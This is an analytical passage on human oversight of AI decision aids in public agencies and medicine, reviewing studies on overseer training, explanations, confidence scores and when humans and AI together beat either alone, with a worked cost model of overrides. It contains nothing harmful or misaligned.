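Proposals for human oversight often treat knowledge as one requirement among several. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning she can change the system or its effects. She needs "epistemic access", or sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she is deciding. She needs enough self-control to carry out her decisions, which an exhausted or bored overseer may lack. Finally, she needs intentions that fit the role. A racist who oversees university admissions might meet the first three conditions and use those abilities to overturn good rankings of Black applicants.

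Epistemic access includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what the overseer can do about it and what would happen if she intervened. Sometimes it also requires social or cultural knowledge. Sterz and colleagues list both training on system errors and expertise in the task as ways to improve epistemic access, so their account does not favour knowledge of the system over knowledge of the case. The overseer can be ignorant of a lot, as long as she knows enough to achieve her objectives.

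That last clause makes the condition hard to dispute but not very informative. By definition, an overseer who fails to prevent harm because they lacked a fact did not know enough. An agency can't use the condition to decide what a training course should cover.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a search for cues that something is wrong, and ask whether the overseer has the right cues, notices them and interprets them correctly. The cues they list are mostly about the system: outputs that drift from their usual distribution, trustworthy confidence estimates, disagreement with an outside benchmark, or signs that conditions differ from those in training. They also provide a template for documenting oversight, with an entry for conditions in which the AI may underperform. They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it exposed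 gaps, such as two overseers of a hiring system who might each leave a problem to the other. This is a good reason to fill in the template, but it does not show that overseers who read the entry on underperformance catch more errors.

Knowledge and power may also be harder to separate than a list of conditions suggests. In a drone-oversight experiment, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one.

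### Practice with failures

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) studied how to prepare people for machine errors. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an automated aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, it silently missed two out of ten faults for half the students and worked perfectly for the others.

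In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to notice the missed fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 percent (two people) of those who had experienced failures. The groups were tiny, but the difference was too large to put down to chance. The students who had experienced failures had also been checking the system's readings more often while everything seemed fine, about 19 times a minute compared with 14.

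Three faults later the aid missed another one, and by then the groups were nearly equal, at 22 and 18 percent. Experiencing one real failure had helped the warned students about as much as training had helped the others. The training was useful because it let students experience their first failure during practice.

For the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with hardly any difference between the groups. One in five of those who ordered it had looked up every reading needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with the opposite training, in which participants practiced with an aid that gave false diagnoses. They then checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch more closely for missed alarms.

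People therefore learned about the particular failure they had met but did not become more vigilant in general. For training to work, an agency would have to expose staff to every important way the system goes wrong. A caseworker who has practised on risk scores that were too low may be no better prepared for one that is too high.

People who use any good system get the opposite kind of experience, a run of correct advice, just by using it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong.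 For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent, which shows that expertise in the task protects people only partly from wrong advice. Because these figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, they do not show how much the early run of correct suggestions contributed.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this kind of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in either experts or novices. The spacecraft experiments fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because training greatly reduced one kind of error but most people still followed a false diagnosis.

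### Descriptions and rules

An agency can also warn overseers about a failure mode when a case of that type comes up. Cabrera and colleagues tested this on 225 people, who spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw the answers along with a note giving the AI's accuracy whenever an item was of a type it often got wrong. The AI was a mock-up, so the researchers controlled its errors. Each person saw 30 items. The AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary ones right, but only two of five in one difficult group and one of five in another.

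On reviews and birds, people with the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone. They were no better on satellite images, which people could already label with about 90 percent accuracy. But the effect of teaching is the difference between having the AI with the notes and having it without them, and overall that difference was not significant in any of the three tasks.

The notes clearly helped with the two woodpeckers on which the AI did worst, removing the harm its answers had caused. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they accepted wrong labels for birds they could have identified themselves.

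The results for fake reviews are more discouraging. Participants learned that the AI was right on only 20 percent of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since each review was either real or fake, they could have reversed the AI's answer every time and been right on 80 percent, without any expertise in hotels. Even so, the notes did not significantly improve performance on these reviews. Cabrera and colleagues think that people who knew the AI was probably wrong still did not know whether to override it. Overseers can therefore fail to act on what they know about a system, even when they only need to reverse its answer.

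Mozannar and colleagues automated the search for failure modes. They had 25 people judge traffic-light images with and without the AI, to learn when people wrongly trusted or ignored it. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar images on which people would do better if they changed how much they relied on the AI, and a language model described each group in words. New participants studied each group as a lesson. They judged an image, learned whether they and the AI had been right, then read the rule for that group and browsed more examples. At the end they repeated the lessons they had got wrong.

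People who took the lessons were right 82.6 percent of the time when working with the AI, compared with 77.2 percent for those who had the AI but no lessons. The AI alone was right 79.0 percent of the time. The untrained group had also read the card listing the AI's inputs and its accuracy on different kinds of image, but they did no better than people working alone. As in the spacecraft experiment, people gained little from being told about failures and more from practising on them.

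It is less clear whether the rules themselves made the difference. Another group scored 80.4 percent after lessons that gave feedback but no stated rules and used sets of images found by a different algorithm. With about 50 people in each group, the gap between 80.4 and 82.6 percent could easily be chance, so some of the gain may have come from practice at spotting traffic lights.

The lessons made no difference in a second task, in which people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5. They scored 75.0 percent without the lessons and 74.4 percent with them. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this may be because people scored only 53 percent on their own, so they had little to add, and because the model's written explanations often contained expressions of uncertainty anyway.

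If an agency can state a rule such as "distrust the AI on reviews with many exclamation marks", it could program the rule and send those reviews to a person without the AI's answer. Cabrera and colleagues reply that fixing a model often breaks something else and may require data that nobody has. This is a good objection to retraining, but sending certain cases to a person doesn't change the model. The overseer would then not need to know about the failure mode, though whoever set up the routing would.

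*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested a version of this idea in an online experiment in which each person made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The designers of the best-performing algorithm assumed that people would follow its recommendations only when they were unsure, and chose the recommendations accordingly. People who used it made better decisions than either people or algorithms alone. The designers' knowledge of the overseers achieved much of what training is meant to achieve.

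Even so, as McLaughlin and Spiess point out, a person can't interpret a recommendation without some idea of which cases lead to it. A recommendation to hire means much more from a system that recommends one applicant in ten than from one that recommends nine in ten.

### Explanations and confidence scores

Overseers often ask to see how an AI reached its answer. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student test answers. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for undeserved points by working out what the AI was good and bad at, and they wanted more insight into its decisions.

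Research on explanations gives little reason to expect such insight to help people catch errors. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) had 69 physicians diagnose chest X-rays. The physicians sometimes worked without help and sometimes saw an AI's diagnosis, which came alone, with a map of the regions that had influenced it, or with four confirmed examples of the disease.

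| Help the physicians received | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 24% |
| AI diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and map of influential regions | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

Neither addition helped the physicians when the AI was wrong. But physicians who saw no AI diagnosis did just as badly on those X-rays, so the images were probably hard. The result is therefore weak evidence of automation bias. It is somewhat better evidence for one of the argument's unstated assumptions, that an overseer can't correct a diagnosis she couldn't have made herself, whatever she knows about the AI.

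*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, compared an AI's overall advice with versions that added explanations, a breakdown of the advice by type of input, or both. The share of decisions in which people rightly followed the AI or rightly overrode it rose from 61.8 percent with the plain advice to 66.9 percent with both additions. This increase does not show better oversight, because people had become more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling good advice from bad. Since the AI was right 75 percent of the time, following it more often led to more correct decisions, and people who accepted all its advice would have scored 75 percent.

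Reviews of the wider literature agree that explanations do not reliably improve how people rely on AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reports that attempts to improve reliance have had mixed results and that explanations have often led people to rely on AI too much. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when an answer is harder to verify.

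Solomon and colleagues cite a survey by Fok and Weld, who found that explanations rarely helped a person and an AI together do better than either alone unless the explanations helped the person verify the answer. Suppose a benefits model flags a claim. A chart showing that "income" counted for 40 percent of the score gives the caseworker nothing to check. An explanation that points to a deposit on 3 March helps her learn about the case, because she can ask the claimant about it and find out that it was a loan from the claimant's sister.

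Confidence scores have the advantage of describing the particular output. Mozannar and colleagues mention a study in which people predicted others' incomes better when they saw estimates of both the AI's confidence and their own. Sterz and colleagues describe conformal prediction, in which the system offers a set of answers that has a chosen probability, say 95 percent, of containing the right one. The system decides if the set has only one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, people restricted to the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer.

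People can still misuse a signal of uncertainty. In the chest X-ray experiment with patient histories, uncertain AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse. A confidence score also reflects only the information the system has. Meehl's equation, for example, gave the professor a 0.9 without accounting for his broken leg. Low confidence can be a sign that the available facts point both ways, but an overseer can't infer from high confidence that the system has every important fact.

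### Whether people with an AI beat the better of the two

If knowing the system makes people good overseers, they should at least improve on what the AI does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments and found that humans and AI together performed, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination outperformed both when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

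Overseers therefore tended to reduce the AI's errors only where people were better at the task than the AI. This is awkward for agencies, which usually buy an AI because it outperforms their staff.

Newer evidence is consistent with this. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to find, screen and analyse new experiments as they appear, estimates that people working with AI perform on average 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The uncertainty interval overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so the difference does not show that people have become worse partners for AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. It also mentions more recent work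 in which training in using AI may have increased the benefits.

These averages include many people who knew little about the system they were using, so they don't show whether teaching would help. Campagner and colleagues give a way to see what an overseer would have to learn. They analysed seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Clinicians using the AI did better than both the AI alone and unaided clinicians in three of the seven studies.

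They consider people who change their answers only when the AI disagrees with them. When the AI is the more accurate partner, they argue, the pair beats both members if and only if the person is right more often than wrong when she keeps her own answer against the AI's. That condition failed in all four studies where the combination did not beat the AI.

Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their own counts from a study of knee scans suggest that the radiologists too rarely accepted the AI's correct answers. The radiologists disagreed with the AI 507 times and kept their own answer in 440 of those cases. When they were right at first, they kept their answer in 202 of 223 cases. When the AI was right, they changed their answer in only 46 of 284 cases, which left 238 wrong. These radiologists needed to know when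 the AI was likely to be right rather than learn more about how it fails.

Experts may be especially prone to rejecting correct AI answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's answer was correct and came without an explanation, tutors got 21 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 13 percent for the public. A course that covered only the AI's failures could make this tendency worse.

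### Distrust, updates and failures nobody has found

A warning about one weakness could make people distrust the whole system. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied an AI's error rate from 10 to 50 percent as it drew diagrams for 577 people. People used the AI less when they saw more errors. Whether the errors came on easy or hard diagrams made no significant difference, although a mistake on an easy task might seem a stronger reason to doubt the system.

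Warning people about an AI's specific weaknesses appears safer than just letting them experience its errors. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, people who received notes on the AI's weak points trusted it no less than people who did not, and were no less accurate on the ordinary items. The spacecraft students who had experienced missed alarms did not become more suspicious of diagnoses. People learn only a narrow lesson from one failure, which also seems to keep their distrust from spreading.

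Updates are a more serious difficulty. Suppose an overseer has learned to reject the bird AI's woodpecker labels, and a new version gets 80 percent of them right. If she keeps rejecting them, four out of five of her overrides will be wrong, and she would do better if she had never heard of the problem. Cabrera and colleagues propose testing each new version and sending users fresh descriptions, which is sensible but means that training must continue for as long as the system is updated. Performance can also change without an update, because the people or conditions that the system deals with change. Gaube and colleagues note that the signs may be visible only across many cases, so an overseer who handles one case at a time could go on applying an outdated rule without noticing.

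Finding failure modes is also harder than it looks in the woodpecker example. Mozannar and colleagues tested their search algorithm on artificial data into which they had built patterns of error. They scored how well the groups it found matched the ones they had built in, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is what random grouping would achieve. The algorithm scored 0.17 on exam questions, 0.07 on everyday photographs and 0.02 on road images. Rival methods did little better on the road images and worse on the exam questions. The lessons on real road images still helped people, so an imperfect list of failure modes can be useful, but a search like this will miss a good deal.

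The search also needs a record of right answers. Anyone can check whether a blurred photograph contains a traffic light by looking at the unblurred version. But an agency that scores families for risk never learns what would have happened to many of the children.

Training can cover only the failure modes that someone has already found. Allegheny County's hotline workers compensated for many wrong scores without knowing that the tool was faulty. In Gaube and colleagues' scheme, someone who checks individual outputs can report a suspicious pattern to the people responsible for the system as a whole. If several hotline workers had each reported a low score that contradicted a thick file, an analyst could have looked for a common cause and found the broken queries.

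## Which errors each kind of knowledge can reveal: a model with numbers

Whether an overseer can catch an error depends on the kind of error as well as on how much she knows. If an analyst had found Allegheny County's broken queries, repairing them would have corrected the score of every affected family, but it would not have shown anyone that one of those families had just taken in a violent relative.

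### Five kinds of error

Consider a benefits agency whose model labels some claims as suspicious. It could go wrong in at least five ways.

| Error | Example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing or false fact about one person | The model counts a loan from the claimant's sister as income | Information about the claimant from outside the record |
| A pattern across a group | The model flags too many people who work irregular shifts | Results for many claims, compared group by group |
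| A fault in the data feed | A query returns zero for some people's past earnings | A comparison of the model's inputs with the original records |
| A wrong target | The model predicts whom staff used to suspect, not who was overpaid | Knowledge of what the model learned to predict and what the decision is for |
| A missing value judgement | The model treats a grieving widower's late form like anyone else's | A view of what the agency ought to care about |

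Either kind of knowledge can expose a fault in the data feed. A caseworker might see that one claimant's past earnings are missing, and an analyst might see that far too many claimants have no earnings on record.

A wrong target is harder to notice. Suppose the agency trained its model on the claims that staff had chosen to investigate. If the model predicts those choices well, an analyst who checks its predictions against the same records will find few errors. A caseworker may realise that one flagged claimant is honest, but she will probably attribute the flag to bad luck. To find the problem, somebody has to ask what the label in the training data stands for.

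More data cannot supply a missing value judgement. For example, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that deciding whether a 35 percent chance of reoffending counts as "high risk" is a normative choice, not an empirical one. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes value judgements in a mathematical model of oversight. The human privately knows what she values, and the AI privately knows how good its proposal is. The AI chooses whether to defer to her, and she chooses whether to override it. Her knowledge of what she values is useful even if the AI has every fact about the affected person. When the values that matter are the affected person's own, as when a patient would rather be comfortable than live longer, they are also facts about that person, and the overseer has to ask the person about them.

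### Unfairness that no single file shows

Suppose 100 claims, 50 from immigrants and 50 from citizens, each contain a small discrepancy that a careful official could reasonably investigate or let pass. The model flags 20 of the immigrants' claims and 5 of the citizens'. An overseer who opens any one file, flagged or not, finds a defensible decision. As with the welfare sanctions in Florida, the unfairness appears only when someone compares the files.

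She also needs enough cases to compare. With five claims from each group, she would expect about two flagged immigrants and one or no flagged citizens, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The comparison alone does not prove unfairness, because the immigrants' discrepancies might have been larger. To find out, someone has to read and compare files from both groups, which requires case knowledge of many people rather than in-depth knowledge of one.

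Even someone who has the totals can misread them. Hsee and Li (2022) found in *A Framing Effect in the Judgment of Discrimination* that people judge the same decisions differently depending on which of two equivalent sets of figures they see. People overlook figures they could work out but haven't been given, and they expect the figures they see to be equal. Suppose 100 men and 200 women apply for a grant, and the agency refuses 20 of each. This sounds fair when reported as half of the refusals going to men, but unfair when reported as refusal rates of 20 percent for men and 10 percent for women.

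### When an override is worth it

An overseer who suspects an error still has to decide whether to act. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, given everything she knows. Let m be the cost of leaving an error in place, and k the cost of a wrong override. If she accepts the output, her expected cost is p × m. If she overrides it, her expected cost is (1 − p) × k. Overriding is better when

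(1 − p) × k < p × m,

which rearranges to

p > k / (k + m).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should override only when the output is more likely wrong than right. If leaving a child in danger is nine times as bad as a needless visit, she should override a decision not to visit when she thinks it has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The values that the model was never given enter the calculation through k and m.

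Both kinds of knowledge affect p. The overseer starts with what she knows about the system, namely how often outputs of this type are wrong. When she learns a new fact about the person, she multiplies the odds of an error by the strength of that fact, as an ideal reasoner does in the radiologists' formula. The same fact can therefore justify an override in one case but not in another.

### An invented example

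The figures in this example are invented. An AI produces 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, of which 100 are wrong. Sixty of the errors come from missing personal facts. The other 40 are among 120 cases where the agency knows the AI is weak. Because the outputs are yes or no, overriding one either corrects an error or creates one.

Overseer A knows nothing about the weak group but learns the details of all 1,000 cases. She catches 42 of the 60 personal errors and 8 of the 40 errors in the weak group, and she wrongly overrides 5 percent of the 900 correct outputs. Overseer B overrides every output for the weak group without looking at any case. Overseer C investigates only the people in that group, catches 32 errors and wrongly overrides 4 correct outputs.

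| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 1,000 | 0 | 120 |
| Errors caught | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| Errors missed | 50 | 60 | 68 |
| Correct outputs overturned | 45 | 80 | 4 |
| Total errors left | 95 | 140 | 72 |

B does worse than no overseer, although everything she believes about the system is true. In the weak group, 40 of the 120 outputs are wrong, or one in three, which is below the threshold of one half. Her policy would make sense only if leaving an error were more than twice as bad as a wrong override.

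A catches the most errors but barely improves on the AI, because she also wrongly overrides 5 percent of its 900 correct decisions, which adds 45 errors. If w is her rate of wrong overrides, she leaves 50 + 900w errors. This is fewer than C's total of 72 when w is less than 22/900, or about 2.4 percent. If w is above about 5.6 percent, the agency would make fewer errors without her.

If A learned more and caught ten more errors, she would leave 85 errors, but if she halved her wrong overrides instead, she would leave between 72 and 73. The cause of those wrong overrides therefore matters a good deal. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi model a judge's prediction as a function of the recorded facts, the relevant facts that only the judge sees, and noise, such as the effect of the defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue.

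The ranking can also reverse depending on how bad each kind of mistake is. C leaves 18 more errors in place than A does, but A makes 41 more wrong overrides. If leaving an error is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong override, A is the better overseer even at 5 percent. That could well be true in child protection and is much less likely for parking permits.

A also needs more than eight times as many reviews as C. C prevents 28 errors with 120 reviews, about one for every four, while A prevents five with 1,000, or one for every 200. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026) account for the number of reviews by adding a penalty to the total loss each time the system consults a person. Even if A never made a wrong override, A would have a lower total loss than C only if the penalty for a review were less than a fortieth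 of the loss from an error.

Suppose one overseer reviews everyone and also knows about the weak group. She does as well as C inside the group and as well as A outside it. She does 880 more reviews than C but leaves 71 errors, only one fewer, because outside the group she corrects 42 wrong outputs but makes 41 correct ones wrong.

The starting odds explain why. Outside the weak group, 60 outputs are wrong and 820 are right, so to justify an override, a new fact must be about 14 times as likely with a wrong output as with a right one. Inside the group, the odds start at one to two, so the fact only has to be more than twice as likely. Someone who knows this can act on weak evidence inside the group and require stronger evidence elsewhere. If that cut her wrong overrides outside the group to 2 percent, she would leave about 46 errors, far fewer than either A or C.

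Which kind of knowledge is more useful depends on where the errors are. If 90 of the 100 errors came from missing personal facts and 10 fell in the weak group, then at the same rates A would leave 80 errors and C about 98. To choose between the two kinds of knowledge, an agency has to find out what causes its errors and how often its staff overturn correct outputs.

### Testing whether people know something the model doesn't

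The example simply assumes that A learns things the model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a test of whether real decision-makers do. Schechtman and colleagues later adapted it for the advisers at Georgia State. It asks whether human judgements predict outcomes among cases that the model cannot tell apart:

1. Pair up cases that have identical inputs, or nearly identical ones.
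2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two human judgements.
3. Count the errors in the swapped data, and repeat the procedure many times.
4. Compare the results with the real judgements. If people know nothing beyond the inputs, the swapped judgements should do about as well as the real ones.

Alur and colleagues tried it on 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. A doctor had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard risk score, uses nine inputs, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, and a doctor can ask about them.

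Suppose two patients have the same nine values. The doctor admits one, who turns out to need urgent treatment, and sends home the other, who recovers. Both decisions are right, and swapping them would make both wrong. If the doctor had made the same decision for both patients, or if both had had the same outcome, swapping would not change the number of errors.

Among 1,808 pairs, 66 swaps would have added errors and 4 would have removed them. A result that lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. Some of those pairs did not match exactly, but among 1,000 pairs that did, the count was 42 to 2. So when the doctors distinguished between two patients who looked the same by the score, and the patients' outcomes differed, the doctors were nearly always right.

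Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would arguably have worked better than relying on the doctors' judgment. That rule would have been right for 60 percent of patients, compared with 55 percent for the doctors, and would have missed hardly any more of the patients who needed care. The doctors knew something useful that the score left out, but they still made more mistakes, mostly by admitting people who could have gone home.

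Passing the test therefore means that people's judgements contain information about the outcome that no algorithm could extract from the same inputs. People who pass may still do worse than the AI when they override it. Alur and colleagues call a pass a necessary condition for people and AI to do better together. In the invented example, if A wrongly overrode 10 percent of correct outputs, 140 errors would remain, 40 more than the AI makes on its own. Given enough matched cases, she would still pass, because she would override half of the wrong outputs and only a tenth of the right ones.

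A pass is also weak evidence that the extra information comes from knowing the person. Emergency doctors have usually just met their patients, and their extra information might come from a question, an examination or a page of the record not used in the score. If the agency added that information to the model, the same doctors might fail the test.

The test has limits that matter for public agencies. It measures only accuracy, so a judge gets no credit for mercy. It also assumes the decision does not change the outcome. This was roughly true in the hospital, because separate specialists usually decided whether an admitted patient needed urgent treatment. The assumption often fails in child protection, because an investigation may prevent the harm that would have shown it was needed.

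Failing the test would not prove that people know nothing extra, since there may be too few matching cases to tell. In a follow-up, *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the patients by the nine inputs into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. They could show that doctors added information on average, but could not identify the patients for whom they did.

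They grouped together patients whom no simple model could usefully separate. With small decision trees as the models, this reduced thousands of possible combinations of inputs to seven groups. A hospital could then ask for a doctor's opinion in the groups where that opinion improves the prediction and rely on the algorithm in the others. Like C, the hospital would study the system to find out where case knowledge is worth collecting, but with better information.

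### What extra information is worth

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to quantify the value of such information. The value is how much better an ideal reasoner could do with both someone's existing decisions and the new information than with those decisions alone.

They illustrate the approach with an umbrella. Getting wet is a loss of 100, and carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 50. If it rains on half of all days, someone with no information should always carry the umbrella, for an average loss of 25 a day, so a perfect forecast would be worth 25 to her. If watching the sky has already reduced her average loss to 5, the same forecast is worth only 5. Likewise, the value of an overseer's knowledge depends on what the AI's output already reflects, not on how much she knows.

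Guo and colleagues tested the idea on 421 people who guessed house prices, first alone and then with an AI. The two AIs were about equally accurate, each off by a little over 14 percent on average. One used two facts whose meaning the researchers had hidden from the participants, and the other used only facts they could understand. As expected, the AI with the hidden facts helped more, but only slightly. It reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. When the screen also highlighted where the AI was adding something new, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

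People often fail to use information they are shown. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which 5,524 people tried to spot faked videos. The AI's answers contained about 65 percent of the value of all the available information, and people's own answers contained about 15 percent. When people saw the AI's answers, their final decisions contained about 30 percent, less than half of what copying the AI would have given them.

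*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of giving a person an AI's advice as the value of what the advice adds to her knowledge, minus the loss from her misusing it. If the loss is larger, she does worse with the advice than without it.

Combining two opinions can help a lot even when neither is much use alone. In the paper's example, one person in 1,000 has a disease. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and each raise a false alarm for 1 percent of healthy people. If only one has given an opinion and it is an alarm, the patient has a 6.5 percent chance of being ill. If both raise an alarm, and they used different evidence, the chance is 83.1 percent.

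Amin and colleagues measure the overlap between the person's evidence and the AI's as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They consider a person who treats the AI's advice as wholly independent of her own evidence and so counts the shared evidence twice, as radiologists did with chest X-rays. When overlap is low, she and the AI do better together than either does alone, until the AI becomes so good that her mistakes in combining the evidence outweigh what she adds. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes her perform worse. When overlap is high, the pair is never the best choice, and the agency should use whichever of the two is better alone. In this model, if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better, the AI alone eventually performs best in every case.

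That conclusion depends on the person never learning to allow for the overlap. The overlap can also change. If an agency starts feeding caseworkers' notes to its model, the AI gains evidence that only people used to have, so caseworkers' reviews may become less valuable as the AI becomes more accurate.

Designers rarely know what a particular overseer has heard or noticed. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) considers software that chooses which facts in a file to point out to her. If she understands how the software chooses, the best selection for someone with no outside information is also the safest one when the designer can't tell what she knows. The designer can therefore choose a sensible way to select facts without first surveying every overseer.

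### When a person and an AI can beat both

Letting the more confident party decide can do worse than relying on the less accurate party alone, even if both judge their own confidence perfectly. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Their result applies to every fixed rule that turns the two parties' probabilities into a yes or no, unless the rule essentially always sides with the same party.

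Suppose an overseer is 95 percent sure of her judgment in each of 1,000 cases and is right in 950 of them, so her confidence is accurate overall. The AI disagrees with her in 60 cases, which could include all 50 of her mistakes. If they do, and she overrides the AI whenever she is 95 percent sure, five out of six of her overrides will be wrong.

The theorem's one exception is that a party who is rightly certain can always overrule the other. This applies to errors visible in the output, such as a refusal letter that contradicts itself. For other errors, the overseer needs to know in which disagreements each party tends to be right. Peng and colleagues note that people can learn this from past cases that record both parties' answers and the outcome.

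When all errors are equally harmful, the override rule matches Campagner and colleagues' condition for a person to beat a more accurate AI, which is that more than half of the person's overrides must be right. Their counts from the seven medical studies show how far each study was from that threshold.

| Study | Overrides that were right | Did clinicians with the AI beat both? |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 83% (45 of 54) | Yes |
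| Bowel lesions | 79% (954 of 1,205) | Yes |
| Ulcerative colitis | 59% (494 of 839) | Yes |
| Small-bowel inflammation | 49% (336 of 686) | No |
| Knee scans | 46% (202 of 440) | No |
| Heart traces | 41% (71 of 173) | No |
| Bleeding risk | 39% (410 of 1,059) | No |

In all three successful studies, however, the clinicians were already more accurate than the AI before they saw its answer, and in the other four they were less accurate. So the figures do not show that clinicians can improve on an AI that outperforms them. They also don't show whether the good overrides came from knowing the patient, knowing the AI or being better at reading the images.

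An overseer who doesn't know how good the AI is faces a harder problem. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when a person can be sure of gaining from an AI's predictions despite that uncertainty. In their basic model the condition is

shared error < guaranteed accuracy × human noise.

Shared error is the strongest correlation there might be between the overseer's errors and the AI's. Guaranteed accuracy is the least accurate she thinks the AI's predictions could be. Human noise is the share of the variation in her own predictions that is error. If the AI tends to err in the opposite direction from her, any guaranteed accuracy is enough for her to gain from its predictions. If they tend to make the same mistakes, she can count on a gain only if guaranteed accuracy or human noise is fairly high. Someone who knows exactly how the AI behaves can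 benefit from any new information in its predictions, without meeting either condition. Testing the AI on cases with known answers is therefore valuable even if it reveals no particular weakness.

Byun and Wilder found that people and AI models tend to make the same mistakes. The errors of people and models had a correlation of 0.96 on a benchmark of forecasting questions and 0.22 on predictions about 43 social science experiments. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because surprising events mislead both people and models. Asking the model to argue against the usual view lowered the correlations to 0.50 and −0.34, and it was the only instruction that made either one negative. The study tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, and newer models may make different errors.

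All of these results assume the overseer already has her knowledge. In practice, she often decides what to find out after seeing the AI's output. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) show in *Does AI Help or Harm?* that the output can then make her final decision worse, even if she reasons perfectly, because checking takes effort and she may do less of it.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a treatment helps severely ill patients a lot and mild cases a little, but harms a third type of patient, who make up 60 percent of the total. A doctor with no AI would run tests before deciding. Advice that shifts her beliefs far enough can convince her that further tests aren't worth the trouble, even when they would have prevented some bad decisions. The paper proves that this cannot happen when there are only two possibilities, such as ill or healthy, but can with three or more. The caseworker faces this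 risk because a family reported to a hotline might be safe, poor, ill or violent.

One remedy, which Campagner and colleagues recommend for other reasons, is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's. The caseworker would then make her calls and read the file without having seen a reassuring score. But she couldn't use the score to decide which families to call first, and C's advantage over A came from knowing where to look.

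## What the law requires overseers to know

Suppose a 78-year-old woman is in a rehabilitation clinic after breaking her hip, and her doctor asks her insurer to pay for two more weeks. The insurer's software predicts that patients like her go home after 16 days, so it recommends refusing. The recommendation is wrong for two reasons. She lives alone on the third floor of a building with no lift, and her therapist has noted that she can't yet climb stairs, but the software doesn't read therapists' notes. The software was also trained on past stays, many of which ended because an insurer stopped paying and not because the patient was ready to leave, so it predicts too short a stay for nearly everyone.

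A reviewer could find the first problem by reading the notes and the second by checking what data the software was trained on. Which of these checks the law requires, if any, depends on where the woman lives and who is paying.

### The EU AI Act and knowledge of the system

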